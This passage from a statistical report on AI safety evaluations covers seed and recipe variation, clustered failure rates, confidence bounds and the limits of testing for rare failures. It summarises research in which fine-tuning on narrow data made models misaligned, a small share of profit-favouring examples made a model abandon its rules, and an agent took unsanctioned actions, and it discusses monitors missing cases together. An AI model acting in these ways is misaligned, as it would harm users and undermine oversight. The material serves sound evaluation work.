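Repeated attempts are most useful when a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Of 112 prompts that asked for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, and few were about self-harm, but the difference suggests that assessors should repeat prompts more on some subjects than on others.

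Repeated responses represent only what one set of weights would do with one prompt at one setting. Larsen's pooled figures weight four temperatures equally, a mix that few users would encounter, so the figure for a single temperature is usually the better guide.

### Variation between recipes

Varying only the seed produces many runs of the same recipe. Suppose the data for the invented recipe had included transcripts in which an assistant gives a password to anyone who claims to be an administrator, and every run learned to do the same. If 2% of the test tasks contained such a claim, each run would fail about six of its 300 episodes on average, and usually between two and eleven. The random draw of tasks would explain the differences between these counts, so the estimated variation between runs would be close to zero.

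Although the ten runs agree, the 2% figure is dependable only for models trained on those transcripts. The rate could be zero with cleaned data, or much higher with more transcripts of the same sort, and the ten results don't indicate which. The problem is worse if the test contains no tasks that trigger this defect, because all ten runs then pass and the last nine results add nothing to what the first one showed about it.

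Real experiments by Fraser and colleagues show the same pattern. In every case they tested, fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers made the model more willing than the base model to fulfil unsafe requests. Agreement between seeds showed that the increase was reliable but did not identify its cause. To find out, the team kept the questions but replaced the human answers with ones Llama itself had written. Harmfulness then rose far less, which pointed to the content of the data as the cause.

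Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a defect that came entirely from the training data. Their three seeds differed in accuracy and format, but all three scored the maximum of 1.00 for reasoning in Greek on Greek questions. When they told a model trained only on Greek reasoning to reason in English, it failed to do so on all 1,000 test items. Retraining on matched Greek and English examples produced a model that reasoned in the language of the question. Training more seeds with the first recipe would have reproduced the defect.

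Changing the training procedure may not be enough either, if the data stay the same. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which control how fast the weights change. They found no run that learned the task equally well but stayed meaningfully better aligned. A schedule is part of the training procedure, so this was a larger change than varying the seed. The experiment used one model and one set of advice, so other procedures might still succeed.

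Changing the training data can greatly change the result. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, 7 of 23 combinations of model and seed showed a significant effect, but all twelve models did when trained on reckless medical advice. Part of this increase may come from the test, since its questions about harm and safety are closer to medical advice than to code.

Even a small part of the training data can affect how a model behaves. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model of about 110 billion parameters to assign ships and crews to trade routes. They trained it first on 190 million tokens (pieces of words) about a charter of rules for dispatchers, then on 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In test cases where the two differed, the model followed the charter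 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time.

The seed probably didn't cause this difference, because Baines and colleagues found the same sensitivity in other model sizes and with other amounts of training text, which would be unlikely if it came from chance in a single run. A seed effect was plausible because the set-up resembles the grammar experiment of Zhao and colleagues, where models trained on ambiguous examples learned one rule with some seeds and a different rule with others.

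The two models seemed alike in ordinary conversation. Both could describe the charter and endorsed it about equally often. An assessor who only asked about their principles would have rated them similarly, so the effect of the change in recipe was visible only in the right context.

If the claim is about recipes in general, it is better to test more recipes than more seeds. Suppose the average failure rate varies between recipes with a standard deviation of τ, and the rate varies between runs of one recipe with a standard deviation of σ. An assessor draws R recipes at random, trains k runs of each and measures every run exactly. The average over all the runs then has variance

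τ²/R + σ²/(Rk).

If τ is two percentage points and σ is one, ten runs of one recipe give a standard error of 2.02 points, and a thousand runs would still give 2.00. Two runs of each of five recipes give 0.95. One run of each of ten recipes would give 0.71, but the assessor could no longer tell how much of the variation came from the seeds.

The formula requires recipes drawn at random from some population, but no such population is available, because developers choose their recipes and next year's may use methods that nobody has tried yet. An assessor can instead vary the factors most likely to matter, such as the source of the fine-tuning data, and report how much the failure rate changes. This tests sensitivity to those particular choices but doesn't give a margin of error for recipes in general.

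An assessor who only wants the failure rate of a shipped model can ignore variation between training recipes. The model's recipe is fixed, and any defect caused by its training data is already in the weights, where a test with suitable prompts can find it. Variation between recipes matters when the developer wants to apply an old result to a retrained model, or when someone cites results for one developer's models as evidence about another's.

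| Level | What varies | What stays fixed | Claim that a sample supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training seed | Initial weights and the make-up of training batches | Architecture, data and training procedure | How models from this full recipe tend to turn out |
| Fine-tuning seed | Chance in fine-tuning | The finished base model, fine-tuning data and procedure | How further fine-tunes of this base model tend to turn out |
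| Prompt and context | Questions, wordings and situations | One set of weights and its settings | How often this run fails on prompts from the same stock |
| Sampled response | The random draws behind each answer | The weights, the prompt and the settings | How often this run fails on this prompt |
| Recipe | Data, base model or training procedure | Whatever the tested recipes share | How much the failure rate depends on the choices that were changed |

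An assessor can vary several levels at once. The invented test varied three, with a new seed and new tasks for each run and new random draws for each answer. This design supports a claim about the recipe on that pool of tasks. Giving every run the same 300 tasks, with two attempts at each, would have been better for estimating how much each level contributed to the variation.

### From small open models to frontier models

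Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those the leading companies sell. The PolyPythias runs stopped at 410 million parameters and Larsen's models at 12 billion. Steadiness did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups on a data mix where the 1.5-billion-parameter version did not. The larger version also made five passes through the data instead of two, so size may not be the only reason. In the grammar task, the larger, six-layer models split, while the three-layer models clustered around 70%.

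Some failures may hardly appear in small models. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code had consistent effects only in open models above 200 billion parameters. Across thirteen models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and effect was 0.67, though the few largest models account for much of it and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. An assessor who had tested only the study's models of 8 billion parameters or fewer would have concluded that training on insecure code was safe.

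Training methods differ too. The fine-tuning studies mostly used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Commercial developers may update every weight, and they add long stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. In a 26-billion-parameter model that did not reason before answering, Baines and colleagues replaced worked examples with a form of reinforcement learning, and the effect of the earlier reading on the model's choices shrank from 34 points to 8. They warn that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies.

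The model that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained three times is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token. They also don't know whether this design makes results more sensitive to the seed than one that uses all its parameters for every token.

Pre-training a frontier model ten times to measure the effect of the seed would be extremely expensive, so evidence about pre-training seeds will probably keep coming from smaller models. One result from PolyPythias suggests that some of this evidence can carry over to larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues described how simple statistics of the weights change during training, fitted that description to models with 31 million parameters, and applied it to the ten largest runs. It correctly identified the two bad runs, but a description fitted to the 14-million-parameter models did not work. The method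 also needed at least 120,000 of the large runs' 143,000 training steps to predict their final scores, so a developer would have to pay for most of a run before learning that it had gone wrong.

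## Computing the rate when failures cluster

In the invented test, 27 of the 30 failures came from one run, so the formula for independent trials gives too narrow an interval for the recipe's failure rate. To correct the interval, the assessor has to measure how strongly failures cluster by run.

### Deciding what counts as a trial

The same records can give several failure rates, so an assessor should state the unit first. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a model from 2023. On 4 of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per prompt is therefore 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not report how many of these met that criterion. Readers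 therefore cannot calculate the rate per response from the card, even though responses are what users receive.

The choice of unit can change the rate substantially. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 attempts at a cyber test. That is about 16 actions per 100 attempts, but only about 8% of attempts included at least one.

The number of independent trials can also be much smaller than the number of prompts. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts and chooses each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would need a fresh start with another operator or seed, and nothing carried over from the first.

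For a claim about the recipe, the invented test has only ten independent units, the runs.

### Testing whether the runs share one rate

Suppose all ten runs had the same 1% probability of failure. The number of failures in a run would then have a mean of 3 and a variance of 300 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 2.97. The actual counts are one 27, three 1s and six 0s. Their squared differences from 3 add up to 642, and dividing by 9 (one less than the number of runs) gives a variance of 71.3. This is 24 times the binomial variance, and the ratio is the square of Lexis's Q.

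The standard test of homogeneity uses the same numbers. With xᵢ for the number of failures in run i,

χ² = Σ(xᵢ − 3)²/2.97 = 642/2.97 ≈ 216.

If the runs shared one rate, this statistic would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. It would average 9 and exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time. Its value of 216 rules out a shared rate, and the bad run alone contributes 194 of that.

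The chi-squared distribution is a rough approximation when expected counts are as low as 3. An assessor can avoid the approximation by randomly reassigning the 30 failures among the 3,000 episodes many times and checking how often the runs come out as uneven as those observed. This would confirm the result here, because chance alone would almost never put 27 failures in one run.

It is safer to allow for clustering than to go back to the simple formula, even when a test finds no significant difference between runs. With only ten runs and few failures, the test can easily miss a real difference. If the ten runs had 8, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 failures, χ² would be 16.8, just short of significance at the 5% level. The variance between runs would still be almost twice the binomial value, which makes the interval about 37% wider.

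### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between runs. It is also the correlation between two episodes from the same run. With m episodes per run, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In the invented data, the design effect is 24, the ratio from the homogeneity test. With m = 300, ρ is 23/299, or about 0.077. An analysis of variance, which estimates the variation within and between runs separately, gives 0.076. The effective sample size is 3,000/24, or about 125, so the 3,000 episodes provide as much information about the recipe's average as 125 episodes that each had their own seed.

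A correlation as small as 0.077 matters here because each episode shares its run with 299 others. It also means that adding more episodes to each run would help little. As m grows, the effective number of independent episodes per run approaches 1/ρ, which is 13 here, and each run's 300 episodes are already equivalent to 12.5 independent ones.

The limit is much tighter when a language model judges the same item repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models decide whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged each item ten times at temperature 0.7. On a benchmark where half the answers were correct, the correlation between a model's repeated judgements of an item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, making ten judgements equivalent to between 1.81 and 1.07 independent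 ones. For the model with the lowest correlation, ten more judgements would have raised the figure only from 1.81 to 1.89.

A model that misjudges an item once will usually misjudge it again. An assessor who uses a model as a grader therefore can't remove most of its mistakes by asking it ten times and taking the majority verdict. The model's own difficulty ratings don't help much either. Those that Zhang and Martinez collected explained at most 35% of the excess variance.

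A design effect estimated from ten runs can be inaccurate. The value of 24 here comes almost entirely from one run. If the developer had trained only the nine better runs, the variance between them would have been 0.75 times the binomial value, the estimate of ρ would have been zero, and the assessor would have seen no reason to widen the interval.

### Intervals with runs as the unit

The simplest way to allow for clustering is to treat each run's failure rate as one observation. The ten rates have a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 2.82 percentage points, so the standard error is 2.82/√10, or 0.89 points. For ten observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96, because the standard deviation is uncertain. The interval is 1% ± 2 points, or −1% to 3%.

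A failure rate cannot be negative. Cutting the interval off at zero would leave the upper end unchanged, and the upper end is no more trustworthy. The calculation assumes that averages over ten runs scatter symmetrically around the true rate, which is roughly correct with many runs, or with a few that have similar rates. Here one of the ten runs supplied 90% of the failures, so the average depends mainly on how many bad runs the developer happens to draw. An interval that extends below zero is a sign that the runs are too few and too uneven for the method.

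In the earlier example, a tenth of the recipe's runs are bad and the true average is 1%. Ten new seeds have a 35% chance of including no bad run. In that case, the assessor would observe a rate of about 0.1%, with a narrow interval that ends well below 1%. The supposed 95% interval would therefore miss the true average more than a third of the time.

Other methods at least avoid impossible values. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, recommends reducing the effective sample size further to allow for the small number of clusters, then using it in the Wilson formula. In the invented data, the effective sample size falls from 125 to 125 × (1.96/2.26)² = 94, and the interval is 0.2% to 5.7%. The interval extends further above the 1% estimate than below it, as it should when a few bad runs can raise the average.

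Anglin tested such intervals in simulations of text classifiers, with several texts from each person. The classifier was right 90% of the time on average, and its accuracy varied smoothly between people. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, an interval similar to the Wilson interval contained the true value 93.0% of the time using the effective sample size alone and 94.7% with the further reduction. Coverage would probably be worse for a recipe that mostly produces good runs and occasionally a very bad one, because the sample may contain no bad runs and no formula can correct for that.

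Kaur also warns against using an effective sample size in the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval. That method requires a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is usually not a whole number. For clustered data, Kaur prefers to model the dependence directly.

The cluster bootstrap is another option. A computer draws ten runs from the original ten with replacement, computes their average and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval, which for the invented data is about 0.03% to 2.8%. This is too narrow, because no resample can contain a run worse than the worst one observed. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time with fewer than 20 people.

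### Beta-binomial and hierarchical models

A beta-binomial model draws each run's failure probability from a beta distribution and treats the episodes within a run as independent given that probability. The beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1, and its two parameters set its shape. They are μs and (1 − μ)s, where μ is the average failure rate and s = (1 − ρ)/ρ. When ρ is zero, all runs have the same failure rate and the model reduces to the ordinary binomial.

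With μ at 1% and ρ at 0.077, the parameters are 0.12 and 11.9. This curve puts most runs close to zero and a few far above it, which describes the ten runs more realistically than a symmetrical bell curve. About two thirds of runs would have no failures in 300 episodes, compared with six of ten in the data, and roughly one run in 40 would have a true rate above 9%.

Fitting the model to the ten counts by maximum likelihood gives an average of 1.0% and a ρ of about 0.06. The 95% interval for the average, based on how quickly the likelihood falls from its peak, runs from about 0.2% to 9%.

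| Method | 95% interval for the recipe's average |
|---|---|
| Wilson interval, 3,000 independent episodes | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| Ten run averages | −1% to 3% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0.03% to 2.8% |
| Wilson interval, adjusted effective sample size | 0.2% to 5.7% |
| Beta-binomial model | 0.2% to 9% |

The last interval is wide because ten runs cannot rule out rare runs that are far worse than any the developer has seen. If the average failure rate were 9%, the best-fitting beta distribution would have about 7% of runs failing more than half the time. A sample of ten runs would have about a 50% chance of including none of these.

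The upper end also depends heavily on assuming a beta distribution. If every run were one of the two types in the earlier example, with failure rates of 9% and 0.11%, the data would give an average failure rate between about 0.1% and 4%. Ten runs cannot show which assumption is better, so an assessor who reports the upper end should also state the assumed distribution.

Ignoring clustering can bias the estimated rate as well as make the interval too narrow. Zhang and Martinez estimated how often their judges accepted wrong answers, using only the repeated judgements, and then checked the results against human labels. The 95% intervals from a binomial model contained the correct value in none of 42 settings, while those from a beta-binomial model contained it in 31. Seven of the beta-binomial model's 11 misses came from settings where the judge accepted wrong answers at least as often as right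 ones, which violates an assumption of the method. The binomial model also underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, because under that model a judge's agreement with itself counts as evidence of accuracy. An assessor with a reliable grader has an easier task, because the outcomes are known and only the rate has to be estimated.

In simulations where the correlation was 0.75 or more, the beta-binomial model still underestimated the error rate, though by less than the binomial model did.

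A beta-binomial model is a simple hierarchical model with episodes grouped into runs. Other hierarchical models can add levels for tasks, prompts or recipes. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a hierarchical model for tests in which an AI model answers each item several times, with responses nested in items and items nested in combinations of AI model and task. Its estimates use partial pooling, a compromise between treating every item separately and treating them all as the same.

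In the fitted beta-binomial model, the estimate for a run with x failures in 300 episodes is

(x + 0.15)/(300 + 14.7).

The estimate for the bad run is 8.6% instead of 9%, and the estimate for a run with no failures is 0.05% instead of 0%. With only ten episodes per run, the adjustments would be much larger. A run with one failure would have an estimated rate of 4.6%, less than half the observed 10%.

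### Three answers from the same data

The best single estimate of the recipe's average failure rate is still 1%. The lower end of the interval is about 0.2%, and the upper end is between 4% and 9% under the more credible models. If a second recipe's failures clustered as strongly and its observed rate were 2%, a developer could not conclude that it was worse than this one, even with 3,000 episodes for each.

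The other runs matter much less when estimating the failure rate of the run that will be shipped. If the developer ships the bad run, its 27 failures in 300 episodes give an interval from about 6% to 13%. The ordinary Wilson formula applies because the claim concerns one set of weights and the assessor drew each task at random and used it once. If the assessor had used 30 tasks with ten attempts at each, the episodes would have clustered by task and the interval would have to be wider. A run with no observed failures needs an upper bound on its failure rate, which is a separate calculation.

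For a new run, the assessor needs to know both the average failure rate and how often the recipe produces bad runs. One of the ten runs was bad, so the observed share is 10%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.25% (one run in 400) to 44.5% (nearly one in two). The exact method is valid here because the seeds are independent and each run counts once.

An informative summary would state that one run in ten failed in 9% of its episodes, that the others failed in about 0.1%, and that the share of bad runs is very uncertain. Some assessors would instead compute a prediction interval from the mean and standard deviation of the ten rates. This is less informative, because the interval runs from −5.7% to 7.7% and excludes the 9% run already in the data.

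### When the clusters are prompts

Assessors who collect many responses to each prompt face the same problem, with prompts in place of runs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) proposes such a method, modelled on the stress tests engineers use to make electronic parts fail sooner. The assessor sends the same safety prompts to a model many times at several temperatures. The method counts a response as a failure unless the judge labels it safe and coherent, and it treats each response as an independent trial.

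Independence is a reasonable assumption for one prompt at one temperature, since every response comes from the same weights and the same text. Broadwater notes that shared server conditions could still make responses correlated, which would make the intervals too narrow. Pooling responses to different prompts causes a larger problem if the result is meant to apply to new prompts. The main comparison uses about 90 prompts. With 50 responses to each of 90 prompts and ρ = 0.5, the design effect would be 25.5, and the 4,500 responses would give only about as much information as 176 independent ones.

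The pooled interval is too narrow for some claims and too wide for others. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five attempts at each problem under each of two prompts. The median correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.74. The pooled interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, but it was about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems alone.

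The pooled interval is too narrow for new problems because it treats five attempts at one problem as five separate problems. It is too wide for the fixed set, by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ), because the binomial formula counts differences in difficulty as a source of error. In the invented data ρ is 0.077, so the pooled interval is only 4% too wide for a claim about the same ten runs on new tasks.

With intervals meant to apply to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public problems instead of a random sample, so these wider intervals apply to new problems only if the new problems resemble the ones they used.

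Intraclass correlation (ρ) can also measure how consistent an AI agent is. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question from two benchmarks. On the 26 hardest questions of GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and a ρ of 0.30, while GPT-5 with web search had an accuracy of 44.2% and a ρ of 0.63. The researchers took the higher correlation as evidence that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more capable.

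Their figures do not support this. The correlation is a ratio, so it can rise because answers to the same question vary less or because success rates differ more between questions. The variance between questions was 0.019 for GPT-4o and 0.160 for GPT-5. Combined with the correlations, this implies that the variance within questions was also higher for GPT-5, at about 0.094 compared with 0.044. GPT-5's results on a given question were therefore less predictable than GPT-4o's, partly because GPT-4o nearly always failed. Comparisons of two agents' consistency should use the variance within questions, which Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting.

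The same test shows why computing an interval requires the correlation. GPT-4o made 64 attempts at each of 26 questions, or 1,664 attempts in all. The paper's formula for independent trials gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points. The paper reports a margin of 5.6 points, which matches the result of treating questions as the unit.

### Spending a test budget

Suppose an assessor tests k runs with m episodes each. Let σ² be the variance of the true failure rate between runs, and w the average variance between episodes of the same run. The earlier variance formula for episodes that share runs then becomes

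(σ² + w/m)/k.

More episodes per run reduce only the second term, while more runs reduce both. In the invented data, σ² is about 0.00076 and w is about 0.0092.

| Runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 0.89 points |
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 0.87 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.53 points |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 0.33 points |
| 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 0.28 points |

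Ten times as many episodes per run would reduce the standard error only from 0.89 to 0.87 points, while spreading the original 3,000 episodes over 100 runs would reduce it to 0.33. If the claim is about the recipe, the assessor should ask the developer for more seeds before asking for more test time.

Training a run costs money too, however. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of attempts per programming problem when new problems are expensive, and the same formula applies to runs. If a run costs as much to train as c episodes cost to test, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

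m = √(cw/σ²)

episodes per run. In the invented data w/σ² is about 12. If training a run costs as much as 1,000 episodes, the best choice is about 110 episodes per run. The 300 in the invented test would be right if training cost as much as 7,400 episodes. These numbers are rough, since the estimate of σ² comes almost entirely from one bad run.

Zhou and colleagues found that, for their programming problems, repeating attempts becomes worthwhile once adding a new problem takes more than about 3.5 times the resources of one attempt. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14% for the typical model, because about 80% of problems had the same result on all five attempts. They used a temperature of 0.3. At a higher temperature, results would probably vary more between attempts, so repetition would help more. They still recommend two or three attempts per problem in a pilot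 test, because ρ can't be estimated from single attempts. It also can't be estimated from a test with one episode per run.

Having few episodes per run also makes bad runs harder to identify. With 30 episodes, a run that fails 9% of the time has a 6% chance of showing no failures. This does not bias the recipe's average, but it matters if the assessor wants to know what share of runs are bad.

An assessor can also allocate attempts as results come in. The scheme in *Knowing When to Stop* stops repeating an item once the model's behaviour on it looks consistent, and stops the whole test once the interval for average performance is narrow enough. The saved attempts go to items where results vary. The stopping rule has to be strict when failures are rare. A run with a 9% failure rate passes its first 20 episodes 15% of the time, so 20 passes in a row are not enough to classify it as good.

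If the claim concerns only the run that the developer will ship, the assessor should sample nearly all episodes from that run. For the bad run, increasing the sample from 300 to 3,000 episodes would reduce the standard error from 1.65 to about 0.52 percentage points, whereas 3,000 more episodes from other seeds would hardly change the estimate.

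## Bounding failures seen rarely or never

Six of the ten invented runs had no failures in 300 episodes, and a developer would probably ship one of them. The usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives such a run a standard error of zero, as if 300 passes proved that it never fails. The assessor instead needs an upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures.

### The zero-failure bound

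If a run fails each episode independently with probability p, it passes n episodes in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 300 clean episodes, the bound is 0.99%. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, about 3.7/n, or 1.2% here, because it leaves 2.5% in the upper tail instead of 5%.

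A single failure in 300 episodes would raise the one-sided bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%, so the invented runs with one failure are not clearly worse than those with none.

The bound assumes that future episodes come from the same pool of tasks and that nobody chose the run for its clean result. A developer who did choose it for that reason can test it on fresh tasks or divide the 5% among the ten runs, which raises the bound to 1.75%.

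### Clean episodes and clean runs

Suppose all ten runs had passed, giving 3,000 clean episodes. For a claim about the recipe, each run is one trial, so n = 10 and, by the formula, up to 26% of the recipe's runs could be bad, meaning almost certain to fail at least once in 300 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the bound on the recipe's failure rate would be 0.1%.

If bad runs fail in 9% of episodes and the rest never fail, the recipe's average could be as high as 2.3%, more than 20 times the 0.1% bound. If bad runs always fail, the average could be as high as 26%. An assessor who assumes nothing about how runs differ gets the same 26% bound, because for any given average, a test with no failures is most likely when every run either always fails or never does.

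The developer needs 59 clean runs to bound the share of bad runs below 5%, and 299 to bound it below 1%. Testing the same ten runs for longer would not lower the 26% bound, though it would detect faults that cause failures less often. A run that fails in 0.5% of episodes has a 22% chance of getting through 300 episodes without a failure.

### Clustering that clean data cannot reveal

To settle on a figure between 0.1% and 26%, an assessor needs to know how strongly failures cluster by run, but cannot measure this from data without failures. The intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures the clustering, is a ratio of two variances, and both are zero when every episode passes. The assessor has to assume a value for ρ or borrow one, perhaps from an earlier recipe that did produce failures.

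If we use the 0.077 from the original invented data, the effective sample size is again 125 episodes, and the bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/125), or about 2.4%. A beta-binomial model gives lower bounds unless ρ is zero. For ten clean runs of 300 episodes each, the two methods give the following 95% bounds on the recipe's average failure rate.

| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
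|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 752 | 0.40% | 0.22% |
| 0.077 | 125 | 2.4% | 0.76% |
| 0.3 | 33 | 8.7% | 2.5% |

The methods disagree because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the bound depends on how many runs would have no failures. The bound also depends on how failure rates are distributed across runs. At ρ = 0.077 the beta-binomial bound is 0.76%, but if each bad run fails in 9% of its episodes and the others never fail, the bound is 2.3%. An assessor who reports any of these numbers should say where ρ came from and what distribution they assumed.

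### Failures that depend on the prompt

Prompts can hide failures in the same way. Suppose one model fails once in 10,000 attempts on every prompt in a large pool. A second model always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. Both have an average failure rate of 0.01%, so a million requests from the pool would produce about 100 failures from either model.

One model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the prompt. A second model always fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts and never fails on the rest. If an assessor samples 100 prompts and tries each 100 times, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or 37%, for the first model. For the second it is 0.9999 to the power of 100, or 99%, because repeating a safe prompt can't uncover a dangerous one. With 10,000 different prompts tried once each, the chance is 37% for both models. If a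 test of 100 prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the share of prompts that always fail is about 3%, however many times the assessor repeats each one.

Real failures can be closer to the second pattern. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine mathematical word problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, occurred when one fraction was 2/7. In another, about a recipe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 86% of its mistakes when the ratio included one cup of water. The model converted cups to teaspoons, which the problem did not call for.

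These figures come from majority votes over many answers, which remove occasional slips and leave the mistakes a model makes consistently. Failures in single answers would be more scattered.

### What a clean benchmark can certify

A bound does not say how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur approaches this by comparing two hypotheses, that the model has a certain failure rate or that it has half that rate. A clean test of n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate, p, by

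((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ.

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a test with that many prompts finds no failures, the odds of a 1% failure rate fall by a factor of about 14. The odds of a 0.1% rate fall only to 0.77 times what they were, so the test provides hardly any evidence against it. The table gives the number of prompts without a failure that Kaur calculates for several standards.

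| Standard | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the odds on this rate by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Less than a 5% chance that a model with this rate passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds on this rate tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds on this rate a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The last row would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined, seven had at least 299 prompts, but the largest had only 2,100. Most are large enough to test for failures that occur in 1% of responses, but all are too small for much rarer ones. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time. For rates below about one in 72,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would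 not halve the odds.

Kaur also reports that, at a rate of 1% with 520 prompts, a clean result is 1.4 times as strong evidence as one failure. Both results favour the lower rate, which is half the higher one. A model would fail about five times on average at 1% and between two and three times at 0.5%, so one failure is fewer than expected at either rate. One failure favours the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%.

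A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence without more trials. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a team of experts gets a harmful answer from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and gets no harmful answer, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence for a failure rate of 0.1%.

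If the experts succeeded equally often with both kinds of model, their failure would not be evidence of which kind they had tested. The 90% therefore has to come from trying the same procedure on a model known to have the fault. The 10% is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Kaur says developers routinely build models with known faults but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them.

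### Limits known from safety-critical software

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers began to control aircraft. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a requirement that software fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met it would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. That is more than a million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines. By the rule of three, an assessor would need about three times as many hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the software met the requirement.

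They examined two ways around this. The first, a reliability growth model, extrapolates from how much a program improves as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

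Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. However, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that confirming independence would require measuring the rate of joint failures, which is as hard as testing the complete system.

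The same reasoning applies to a language model with a second model monitoring it. If each misses 0.1% of cases, both miss one case in a million only if their mistakes are unrelated. Confirming that figure directly would take about three million cases without a joint failure.

A test of that size is possible for language models when episodes are short. Ten thousand copies running one-minute episodes could complete three million in five hours, but three billion would take about seven months. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure very low failure rates when a test runs much faster than normal use, but warn that checking an output often takes longer than producing it.

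### Adding what the assessor knew before the test

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish extreme reliability, and gave a Bayesian version of the argument. Suppose someone initially considers every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After n passes with no failures, the probability that the next m episodes will also pass is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 passes, the chance of another 300 is only about 50%. After 3,000, the chance of a million more is 0.3%.

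Other priors give different answers. In the beta-binomial model fitted to the ten invented runs, most runs fail very rarely, so a run with 300 passes has a 90% chance of passing the next 300 times. Confidence that a run will go on passing for a long time therefore has to come partly from evidence outside the test, and people will disagree about that evidence.

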